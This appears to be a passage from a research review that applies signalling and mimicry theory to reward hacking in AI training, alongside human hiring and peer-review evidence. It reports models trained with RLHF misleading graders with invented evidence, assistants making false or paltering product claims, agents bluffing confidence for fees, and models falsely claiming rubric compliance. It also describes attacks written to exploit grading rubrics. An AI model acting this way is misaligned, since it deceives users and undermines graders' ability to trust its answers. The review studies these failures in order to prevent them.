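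Other recent methods differ mainly in when they update the rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the generator and the policy together within each training step, and reports better results than both fixed rubrics and earlier ones that change. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) updates the rubrics when scores have stopped distinguishing the policy's answers, which beat the best fixed schedule on all eight tasks. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors but keeps the original requirements, which should stop the rubric from drifting from its purpose.

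*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that rubrics of this kind adapt only to behaviour that the policy has already produced. Before training, its method simulates a policy that exploits the rubric to find weaknesses, then repairs the rubric. This could prevent exploits before they occur in training, but only those that the simulation finds.

### A simulated population of models

Eicher simulated what happens over many generations when developers build new models from those that pass tests of their values. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value (its effect on the world) and a signal (its effect on the test). The test measures only signals, and models that score well leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if its true value is negative but its signal is positive.

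In one version, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups. Benign beliefs had high value and a strong signal on average, neutral ones were low on both, and deceptive ones had negative value but the same strong signal as the benign ones. The test favoured benign and deceptive beliefs over neutral ones but did not separate the two. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive group, about 32% of the final population was deceptive.

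The two percentages are measured differently. The 10% classifies beliefs by the group they came from, while the 32% includes any belief with negative value and a positive signal. Some beliefs from the neutral group also fit that description, so the true starting share was above 10% and a threefold increase overstates the change. A simpler version of the simulation allows a fairer comparison. In that version, 25% of beliefs should be deceptive at the start if signals are unrelated to value, and about 35% were deceptive at the end.

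Eicher then tried several changes to the tests. New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did not help on their own, and the models' average true value fell. Gradually strengthening the link between signal and value lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores also fell. Combining both changes with mutation, which occasionally gave new models beliefs that their parents lacked, worked best. It lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without a significant change in test scores.

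Mutation probably helped because selection needs variety, much as retraining needs a policy that still produces good answers. But Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so one of them may have been unnecessary. The simulation also assumes that evaluators improve, and cannot show how they would. Its mutations draw on a fixed pool of beliefs, so no model can develop a kind of deception that the pool does not contain.

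### A race, convergence or a slower failure

An endless race would require the policy to exploit a new cue after each correction. Lamparth and colleagues observed one such shift, from length to confidence, but did not correct the second cue to see whether the policy would shift to a third. None of these experiments produced the cycle that Norrström and colleagues describe, in which the receiver gives up discriminating and later has to start again.

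Retraining gives the best evidence of convergence, but its results depend on the labels. Wolf and colleagues trained small reward models on data labelled by a large one, and the small models became more like the large one, which was also the standard of quality. If human labellers prefer numbered steps even in wrong answers, a retrained reward model will learn that preference more accurately. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that graders and policies that adapt to each other often end up with shared blind spots. Whether retraining works therefore depends heavily on whether people learn to discount a copied cue.

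Rubric Dropout best fits the description of a slower failure, since quality still peaks and falls. On present evidence, it is safest to expect that other corrections that leave the grader's judgement unchanged will also slow the failure rather than prevent it. Retraining on reliable labels can do better, and DynamicRubric may too, but researchers have followed both for only a few rounds.

A longer experiment with known cues planted in a judge could distinguish the three outcomes. Researchers could plant several cues, wait until the policy exploits one, remove the judge's bonus for it and continue training, then repeat this for each cue that takes its place. In a race, new cues would keep spreading and quality would fall by about the same amount each time, whereas in a converging process each fall would be smaller than the last. The researchers would also need control runs in which they never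 removed a bonus, because a cue that spreads after a correction might have spread anyway.

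## Whether people stop trusting a cue that has been copied

Retraining can stop a reward model from rewarding a copied cue only if the people who label the new answers discount that cue. The evidence on whether people do this comes from paid graders of AI answers and from employers and peer reviewers, who have received large amounts of AI-written text since 2023.

### Graders of a trained policy

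Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after it was trained on human preferences or a substitute for them. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 graders had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

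The researchers trained the reading policy against two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, whose results matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other.

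| | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Mistaken judgements of all answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 42.9%, then 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 40.8%, then 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6%, then 47.9% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |

The policies hardly improved at the tasks, but people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. Graders who read the arguments of the policy trained with the specialised reward model were wrong more than half the time on the reading questions, which is worse than chance.

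Before training, wrong arguments often had visible flaws, such as supporting one answer and then concluding with the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, such as statistics. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a student wrote. After training, they could pass all of a student's three to five tests and were harder to read. Consistency and passed tests had been valid cues, and training made them more common in wrong answers.

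Carelessness does not explain the results. Graders used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the policy's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs. They also earned $3 for a correct reading judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. But nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version of the policy had written an answer, so the experiment measures how well people judged the trained policy's answers, not whether they would have learned to distrust it with practice.

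Other researchers later examined the code and found that the reading policy had little chance of being right. During training it received only the beginning of each passage, which they estimated was too little to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage during training, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

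These researchers repeated the training with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages, and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen slightly. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance without falling. They did not repeat the other two experiments or ask people to judge the new answers. The original team replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because real graders often lack time to check a long text. They added that many training systems shorten their inputs.

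People did accept more wrong answers from these policies, even though they were paid to be accurate, and this criticism does not change that. It does cast doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such policies often, and the sizes of the effects are probably a poor guide to how often it would. The criticism also fits the earlier prediction that mimicry will be most severe on questions a policy cannot answer. A policy with only a fragment of the passage could improve little except its argument, whereas with the full passage it could also raise its score by being right. But missing information was not the only cause, because in the last version of the repeated experiment the newer model did not become less accurate even with shortened passages.

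### Users who are satisfied with false claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that disregards the truth. One of the paper's experiments used a simulated shop where customers could see only the prices and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else. Training rewarded the assistant for customers' immediate satisfaction. The researchers then counted how often it said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted.

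| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The first two rows give *a* and *b* from the acceptance rule, which are the shares of good and bad cases that show a cue. Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to make the claim when it was true as when it was false, but after training it was only 1.4 times as likely. If half of the products had the feature, a customer who relied on the claim would have been right 88% of the time before training and 59% afterwards.

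More than 80% of the trained assistant's responses received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language they measured also became more common. The most harmful after training was paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The associated loss to customers nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' measure of decision quality.

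These were small models, and another AI model identified most of the misleading language. People who tried to identify it agreed only weakly with one another, although the AI judge matched their majority verdict in 70–90% of cases. The weak agreement suggests that such language is hard to notice even for people who are looking for it. The customers' satisfaction is less surprising, because they could not inspect the product when they gave their ratings.

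### Employers and tailored applications

Employers on Freelancer.com have more reason to be careful, since they pay for the work. They post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take some effort, so a tailored proposal could act as a signal of the kind Spence described. In April 2023 the site gave workers on certain paid plans a tool that writes a tailored proposal in one click, and employers cannot see who has used it.

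In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had an AI model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely each one engaged with its job. The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the last four months of the data.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
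| Average score for tailoring | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance that a hired worker finishes with five stars, per extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer reading the job post and writing their proposal wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to do the job well if hired. Among proposals written with the site's tool, those that took longer were less tailored on average. Time spent still predicted good work, but employers could not see it and could no longer infer it from the text.

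Employers seem not to have discounted tailoring enough. In 2024 it no longer detectably predicted who would do well, but employers still treated it as worth about $15. They may have liked tailored proposals for other reasons, such as easier communication. The ratings also cover only workers who were hired. If employers hired people with generic proposals only when something else about them was impressive, tailoring would look less informative among those hired than among all applicants. But the figures from before ChatGPT have the same problem.

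Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often than in the market before ChatGPT, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they could not easily make up for this by charging less. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages more than made up for hiring weaker workers.

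In the simulation, as expected, a loss of trust harms competent senders most. The direction of this result follows partly from the model's assumption that able workers can produce strong signals more easily. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas real employers still gave tailoring some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs from the months around the tool's launch. They measured tailoring by the overlap in wording between a proposal and the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) was 52% weaker, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers relied more on workers' past reviews, and the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger.

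The tool most helped the workers who had previously written the least tailored proposals. The model of Cowgill and colleagues predicts that AI will make writing less informative under this condition.

The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool, but it also weakened by 36% for those written without it. Some of the latter may have come from ChatGPT, but the fall suggests that the imitations hurt honest writers, as mimics hurt the originals in the classical theory. Employers seem to have become more distrustful in general, and the larger fall for proposals written with the tool suggests that they also recognised some of the AI-written text.

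Cui and colleagues found evidence against two less interesting explanations for the weaker link. If employers cared only about whether a proposal passed some threshold of tailoring, the tool could have weakened the average link just by lifting most proposals above it. But when Cui and colleagues divided proposals into ten levels of tailoring, the advantage of every higher level over the lowest had shrunk. Employers might also have read each proposal less carefully because they received more of them. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. But Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications after the tool's launch, and the link weakened within the first month.

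The two studies agree closely, but they used the same website, so neither independently confirms the other. Tailoring also explained less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks even before the tool was introduced. In the months after its introduction, the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work did not noticeably change. Cui and colleagues suggest that past reviews made up for some of the lost information.

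*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. It mostly improved standardised passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. So knowing about imitations need not make receivers distrust every good letter, and can make them value the letters they believe to be genuine more highly.

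### Complex prose in scientific papers

Peer reviewers may also take good writing as a sign of good work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, often before peer review. They inferred AI use from word choice in the abstract and measured the complexity of the writing by word and sentence length. They checked which preprints posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

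More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The researchers found the same reversal in the preprints when they used other measures of complexity, and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2024. They conclude that complex AI-generated prose often disguises weak research. In the terms used for the factorial example, complex writing has gone from an informative cue to a reversed one, at least among AI-assisted papers.

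This evidence has an unusual weakness because quality is measured by the judgement of the receivers, who here are the reviewers. Reviewers who disliked prose that sounded like AI would have rejected more of these papers even if the research was as good as any other. The result still shows that complex AI-assisted writing did not win reviewers over on the whole, but it doesn't show whether they recognised that the research was weak or penalised the writing itself.

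Selection could also produce the reversal without any change in the quality of anyone's research. Suppose half of all papers are strong. Among papers written without AI, 60% of the strong ones and 40% of the weak ones have complex prose. In a second group, all the authors use AI, but those with weak papers more often let it rewrite everything, so 60% of the weak papers and only 30% of the strong ones have complex prose. An editor who cannot tell the groups apart sees a mixture of the two.

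| Papers in the pool | Chance that a complex paper is strong | Chance that a plain paper is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unassisted | 60% | 40% |
| 1,000 unassisted and 200 AI-assisted | 56% | 44% |
| 1,000 unassisted and 1,000 AI-assisted | 47% | 52% |
| 1,000 AI-assisted | 33% | 64% |

Despite the reversal among AI-assisted papers, complexity can therefore still be useful to an editor who receives every kind of paper, depending on how common the AI-assisted ones are. In this example, it remains useful when one paper in six is AI-assisted but is slightly misleading when half are.

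The detection method adds to the problem because, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, it almost certainly misses authors who edit AI-written text heavily. It counts their papers as unassisted, so if these authors also tend to do better research, the papers left in the AI-assisted group will look worse. The researchers controlled for field and date, but they do not claim to have shown that AI caused the reversal.

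### Readers who do not think of AI

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, found much less suspicion among people who read a single message. In November 2024 they asked 647 Americans to imagine being emailed a thank-you note from a friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all of the emails. Readers then rated the supposed sender on ten qualities, including sincerity, intelligence and skill.

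| What readers knew about the message | Average impression of the sender |
|---|---|
| Told that the sender wrote it without AI | +0.39 |
| Told nothing about AI | +0.43 |
| Told that it might or might not be AI-written | +0.13 |
| Told that AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

The ratings are in standard deviations from the average. Readers who were told nothing about AI judged the sender about as favourably as those who believed no AI was involved, and the small difference was not significant. Yet 46% of all participants had used AI to write or edit a message within the previous two weeks.

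A reminder that AI might be involved lowered the ratings only slightly. Zhu and Molnar treat the rating under uncertainty as a weighted average of the ratings for human and AI writing. By this calculation, readers thought there was a 19% chance that AI had written the message. For the cover letter it was 14%, the lowest of the four. Employers on Freelancer.com had cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half the year before, so the type of text alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

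These readers may have been less naive than the 46% figure suggests. Someone who used AI once in two weeks may have written every other message without it, so the chance that AI wrote any one message could be well below 46%. But it was certainly above zero, and readers who were told nothing behaved as if it were zero. The ratings also mix judgments of sincerity with judgments of competence. A reader may think less of someone who uses AI for a thank-you note because it seems insincere, without concluding anything about that person's competence.

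### Why some receivers adjust and others do not

In classical mimicry theory, receivers learn from their mistakes, but this doesn't explain the employers' response well. Cui and colleagues point out that few employers on the site hire repeatedly, so most had little chance to learn from a disappointing hire based on an AI-written proposal. Employers with no earlier hires on record also relied less on tailoring after the launch. They may have heard about AI in the news or noticed how many polished proposals they were getting. People can thus discount a cue because they understand how easy it has become to copy, even if it has never fooled them.

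The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% among employers who had hired before the launch and by 28.5% among the others. Cui and colleagues suggest that experienced employers were more aware of the change, but they may have reacted more only because they had trusted tailoring more. Before the launch, an increase of 0.1 in tailoring, on a scale from 0 to 1, went with an increase in the chance of a callback of 0.49 percentage points from experienced employers and 0.36 from the rest. After the launch, the figures were about 0.24 and 0.26, so the two groups ended up giving tailoring almost the same weight.

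Feedback may affect how much people discount a cue more than whether they discount it at all. An employer who hears about AI-written proposals knows to trust tailoring less, but not how much less. This could explain why employers still paid for tailoring a year after the launch, even though it no longer predicted good work. A grader who learned which answers were right could estimate *a* and *b* directly, and would know when to stop trusting the cue.

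Seeing many texts together can partly replace feedback. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. If most of them are suddenly well tailored, an employer can infer that tailoring no longer distinguishes the best workers. The readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment saw one message each, with nothing to compare it to. Similarly, a grader who sees one answer at a time may not notice that the policy now numbers its steps in every answer.

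The studies provide weaker evidence about stakes, because none of them varied the stakes alone. The pattern does fit the acceptance rule, since employers had money at risk and the readers of imaginary emails had nothing to lose. Wen and colleagues' graders also had money at risk, but on the reading questions they lost $1.50 for accepting a wrong answer and the same amount for rejecting a right one. *C* and *B* were therefore equal, which gave the graders no reason to be strict. Repeating the experiment with a much larger deduction for accepting wrong answers would be informative.

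Employers could also turn to past reviews, which are harder to fake than a proposal. A grader with three minutes and a long passage has little to go on besides the argument, and a grader who distrusts the argument still doesn't know which answer is right. Cui and colleagues expect the loss of written signals to do more damage where there is no good substitute, as with college applicants or people seeking a first job. Even on Freelancer.com, greater reliance on reviews probably favours established workers over able newcomers, who have no reviews.

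Many of the people whose preferences train AI models are more like these graders than like the employers. Wen and colleagues note that much of this feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on a judgement. They may never learn which answers were right and usually lose little by being wrong, so they may well keep trusting a copied cue.

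## What makes signals of competence honest again

A grader who stops trusting a copied cue still needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones. In theory, faking a signal stops when the signal is a greater burden for weak senders than for strong ones, when weak senders cannot produce it, when receivers punish faking, or when both sides want the same thing. Developers can try to create these conditions by checking answers, penalising misplaced confidence, asking for evidence instead of claims, and letting a model's record affect how much people trust it.

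### How many answers to check

As shown earlier, the penalty needed to deter false claims of verification depends on how often graders catch them, which depends partly on how many answers they check. Suppose they check a random share *p*, and a false claim, or bluff, earns *R* if accepted and costs *K* if caught. If a check always exposes a bluff, bluffing gains on average

$$(1-p)R - pK$$

This is negative once *p* exceeds *R*/(*R* + *K*). With *R* = 1 and *K* = 9, checking slightly more than one answer in ten is enough. With *K* = 99, slightly more than one in a hundred is enough, so a severe penalty can replace most of the checking.

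Real checks are imperfect. If a check catches a bluff with probability *t*, the share the grader must check to deter bluffing rises to *R*/((*R* + *K*)*t*). If a check also fails an honest claim with probability *f*, and the grader checks just enough to deter bluffing, an honest claim keeps a fraction 1 − *f*/*t* of its reward on average.

| Bluffs caught when checked (*t*) | Honest claims wrongly failed (*f*) | Share of answers to check | Reward an honest claim keeps |
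|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 80% | 4% | 12.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 15% | 10% | 67% | 33% |

A larger penalty lowers the share of answers that need checking but leaves the last column unchanged. Only a more accurate check protects honest answers. If a check caught fewer than 10% of bluffs, even checking every answer would not deter bluffing at this penalty.

The training method can also weaken a penalty. GRPO scales rewards within each group of answers, so one very low score shrinks all the differences in its group. Suppose each group has eight answers, of which four bluff and four make no claim and score 0. With *R* = 1, *K* = 9 and perfect checks, training would favour bluffing until the grader checked about 28% of answers, nearly three times the 10% given by the formula. When the grader checks 10%, about two-thirds of the groups contain no caught bluff,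 so no low score shrinks the advantage of bluffing in those groups.

In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) derive a similar condition that also includes the resources needed to write an explanation. They had one GPT-4.1 agent propose trades and another audit a random share of them. In one version, the trader gained 2 for a bad trade that got through and lost 1 for a failed audit, so cheating should have been profitable unless audits exposed at least two-thirds of it. The auditor checked only 30% of proposals, yet just 0.4% of the approved trades broke the rules.

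With the ordinary payoffs, fewer than 1% of approvals were bad even without audits. The trader apparently had little tendency to cheat, so this result doesn't show that light auditing deters cheating. The researchers instructed the trader but did not train it on its payoffs, and a policy that had learned from thousands of rewarded bluffs might behave differently.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

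A penalty for errors can also depend on the model's stated confidence. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score. The rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best score on average. The squared deduction described earlier is proper, but deducting the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome is not. The table compares the two for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

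| Stated confidence | Average deduction, distance | Average deduction, squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the grader deducts the plain distance between the stated chance and the outcome (1 or 0), the model scores best by exaggerating to certainty. If the grader deducts the squared distance instead, a model that states *s* when the true chance is *q* loses *q*(1 − *q*) + (*s* − *q*)² on average, so any misstatement increases the average deduction by the square of its size.

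That loss is small for modest exaggeration, which matters if the model gains from being chosen. Suppose a user accepts only answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%, and the model gains 0.1 from each acceptance. Overstating 60% as 80% then loses the model 0.04 and gains it 0.1. The model would do the same for every answer with more than about a 48% chance of being right. Multiplying the deduction by 40 would limit the exaggeration to answers with more than a 75% chance of being right, but no finite multiple would eliminate it.

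*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) cites earlier proofs that some guarantees of truthful reporting fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision. The paper's own game is harder for the user because she cannot score the reports at all. The agent earns its fee whenever she hires it, and its only incentive to report truthfully is the risk of losing her trust.

### When a model earns by being trusted

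In this game, a user has two tasks to complete, one after the other. She can do each one herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay an AI agent a fee to try, which is less of a burden but may fail. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. Honest agents report truthfully, while strategic ones report whatever earns the most fees. The user doesn't know which kind of agent it is or how able it is, and she sees whether it succeeds only if she hires it.

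In the version that Arghal and colleagues tested, agents succeed at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. A completed task is worth 1 to the user, the agent's fee is 0.1, and doing the work herself costs 0.5, so she should hire the agent only if its chance of success is above 60%.

Honest reporting by everyone cannot last. If the user believed every report, she would blame any failure after a report of high confidence on bad luck, because agents fail at some easy tasks too. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep her trust even if it failed.

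Whether she should rely on a high report depends on what Arghal and colleagues call the trust index. It compares real competence with bluffing, on the assumption that strategic agents claim high confidence on every hard task:

$$\Psi = \frac{\text{chance that the task is easy}}{\text{chance that the agent is strategic and the task is hard}}$$

With these numbers, a high report in the final round is worth acting on only if the index is at least (0.6 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.6) = 1.8. If half of the tasks are easy and half of the agents are honest, the index is 0.5/0.25 = 2, so she should act on the report. If only 30% of agents are honest, it falls to 0.5/0.35, or about 1.4, and she should do the work herself. Greater ability can compensate for less honesty. With 30% of agents still honest but 62% of tasks easy, the index is about 2.3. This is the same as the acceptance rule, except that bluffs replace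 laid-out wrong answers.

Reputation only partly restrains the agent in the first round. If the user's trust would survive one failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. Otherwise, it weighs the present fee against an 85% chance of losing the next one, and if it cares enough about the future, it bluffs only some of the time. It never stops completely, because if it did, the user would attribute failures to bad luck and bluffing would not hurt its reputation. A better reputation can allow more bluffing, since the user excuses more failures. A strategic agent may also understate its confidence, but only when the user believes that honest agents are a minority.

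Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the easy ones. If every agent behaved this way and half the tasks were easy, a task reported with high confidence would have slightly less than a 60% chance of success, and the user would no longer gain by acting on the report.

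The model bluffed about 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts that a strategic agent would always bluff, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would hire it. Its choices were nearly always consistent with its stated payoff estimates.

The prompt described the model as strategic and instructed it to maximise its fees, so the result does not show that it would bluff without those instructions. The bluffing rate ranged from 56% to 86% across five wordings of the prompt, and the main results come from the version with the least bluffing. But the model could mislead without misjudging its own ability, so better calibration alone would not have prevented the bluffing.

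Real mathematics questions gave a similar result. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and 19 points inside it. Confidence was higher inside the game but less informative, since the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell by half, from 0.29 to 0.14. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

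For a user who takes reports at face value, the bluffing measured in the main experiment eliminates 68% of the gains that honest agents would bring. A user who knew exactly how often agents bluff could recover only 29% of this loss. The other 71% is lost because the reports no longer contain the necessary information, so scepticism cannot recover it. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would be better off without an agent unless at least 64% of them were highly able. These calculations assume an idealised user and two rounds, but they suggest why employers who discount tailored proposals may avoid some bad hires without getting better at finding good ones.

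### Evidence instead of claims

A grader can refuse to credit a claim of competence and look for the content that should support it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, tried this on small models trained to answer science questions, with the language model Qwen3-32B as judge. Some of the small models had first learned to imitate complete answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. Others had first learned from the larger model's predictions of each next word in text the small models had written themselves.

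The first kind of preparation led to mimicry. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, one model prepared this way wrote that its answer presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric. It gave no derivation, but the judge awarded it full marks. A model prepared the other way wrote out equations and scored 0.65 out of 1.

The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and had the same judge regrade the answers that contained them. This time they instructed it not to credit bare claims of correctness and required it to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit for any criterion whose quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without supplying one.

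| After 600 steps of training against the judge | Prepared on complete answers | Prepared on word-by-word predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers containing suspect claims | 75.2% | 1.7% |
| Average score, original grading | 0.830 | 0.894 |
| Average score after regrading | 0.404 | 0.889 |

The judge's second reading lowered the average score from 0.830 to 0.422, and checking the quotations lowered it by only another 0.018. The second reading introduced the new instructions and the demand for quotations together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But the same judge gave both sets of scores, so it could evidently recognise many empty claims once it had to look for the content.

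Wang, Shi and colleagues used this stricter grading to measure the damage, not to train a model. A policy trained against it might learn to write sentences that are easy to quote but wrong. The bluff took a different form in another of their runs, where the larger model had no instruction to maximise its score. There, the small model came to write outlines of answers, with items such as a reminder to provide a quantitative example. The judge gave full marks to an outline that included an instruction to explain why solid-state drives need no defragmentation. By the end of that run, a keyword rule flagged 43% of answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.68 to 0.36.

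A model's behavior before training also seems to matter. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that the larger model's answers already mixed claims of compliance with real content, and that training reinforced the claims because the judge rewarded them. This fits the earlier argument that a policy can exploit a cue quickly only if it already produces that cue. Developers may be able to delay some bluffs by keeping them out of the examples a model learns from.

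### Attacking a rubric before a model does

Better evidence does not help if the rubric has the wrong criteria. In RubricArmor (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacking model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds.

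One simple rubric's only criterion was that an answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also required the correct location. The rubrics barely got longer, so most of the improvement probably came from better criteria rather than more criteria.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. RubricArmor's rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, versus 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out a bad answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad.

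Policies trained on RubricArmor's rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures. For one of the three policies, the strongest earlier method won slightly more comparisons overall, but RubricArmor led once the scoring was adjusted for length and style. That suggests its rubrics rewarded superficial polish less, though the researchers did not measure reward hacking directly.

Some faults are harder to spot because the rubric itself rewards false confidence. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains questions that the supplied evidence cannot answer, so an honest answer has to say so. One question was about the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, which the evidence did not give. A language model's rubric gave 30 of 100 points for stating a single percentage without hedging, and more for putting it at zero. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest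 one scored 36.

Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 of these questions, and Claude Opus 5 wrote answers to exploit the rubrics. An attack succeeded if it scored at least as well as an honest answer while making claims that went against a prepared list of what the evidence allowed. The success rate ranged from 8% against the best rubric writer to 26% against the worst. On 45 questions chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it ranged from 36% to 98%. A crude rubric that only favoured decisive answers failed on 64% of those 45 questions, a lower failure rate than seven of the eleven models had.

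No attack succeeded against rubrics based on the prepared lists. This shows that someone who already knows what an honest answer may say can grade the questions safely, but a rubric writer often does not know this. An added instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped somewhat. For the three models that received it, the attacks' success rate on the hard questions fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Even before correction for multiple tests, only the last drop was statistically significant.

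The measured rates also depend on which model checks the attacks. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the model that decided whether an attack had broken the rules. The success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. RubricArmor also depends on its judge, because it can repair only the defects that the judge detects. Running its repair cycle on these unanswerable questions would be an informative next test.

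### Who pays for honesty

When poor answers look competent, someone has to tell them apart from good ones. In a theoretical paper, *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) argues that this burden falls on the user, and most heavily on people who know little about the subject or about AI. Hila compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, since each person may sensibly accept answers without checking, but if everyone does, shared standards of accuracy decline and everyone is worse off.

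The audit example shows how much users can lose when checking is left to them individually. Suppose a check always works and takes 1 unit of effort, while accepting a bluff loses a user the equivalent of 20 units. Checking an answer is then worthwhile only if the chance of a bluff is above 5%. If bluffs become rarer than that, users stop checking, and bluffing becomes worthwhile again. The share of bluffs should therefore settle near 5%, where users lose an average of 1 unit per answer whether they check or not. A developer who commits to checking slightly more than one answer in ten could deter bluffing with about 0.1 units of effort per answer.

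The commitment matters because the checks will then find almost nothing, so stopping them will look like an easy saving. Even so, auditing is worthwhile only if bluffs do enough harm. If 40% of answers would otherwise be bluffs, the harm to users from each accepted bluff must exceed about 0.25. A less accurate check raises that threshold because the developer has to check more answers and either compensate for the penalties on honest answers or accept them.

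*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can show their ability by polishing a cover letter with AI or by taking a supervised work trial, where AI is less help. When weak applicants can imitate able ones more easily, able applicants have to produce more polished letters to stand out. The extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them, even if employers still identify every able applicant correctly. A company selling AI can profit from making imitation easier, because able applicants then buy more help.

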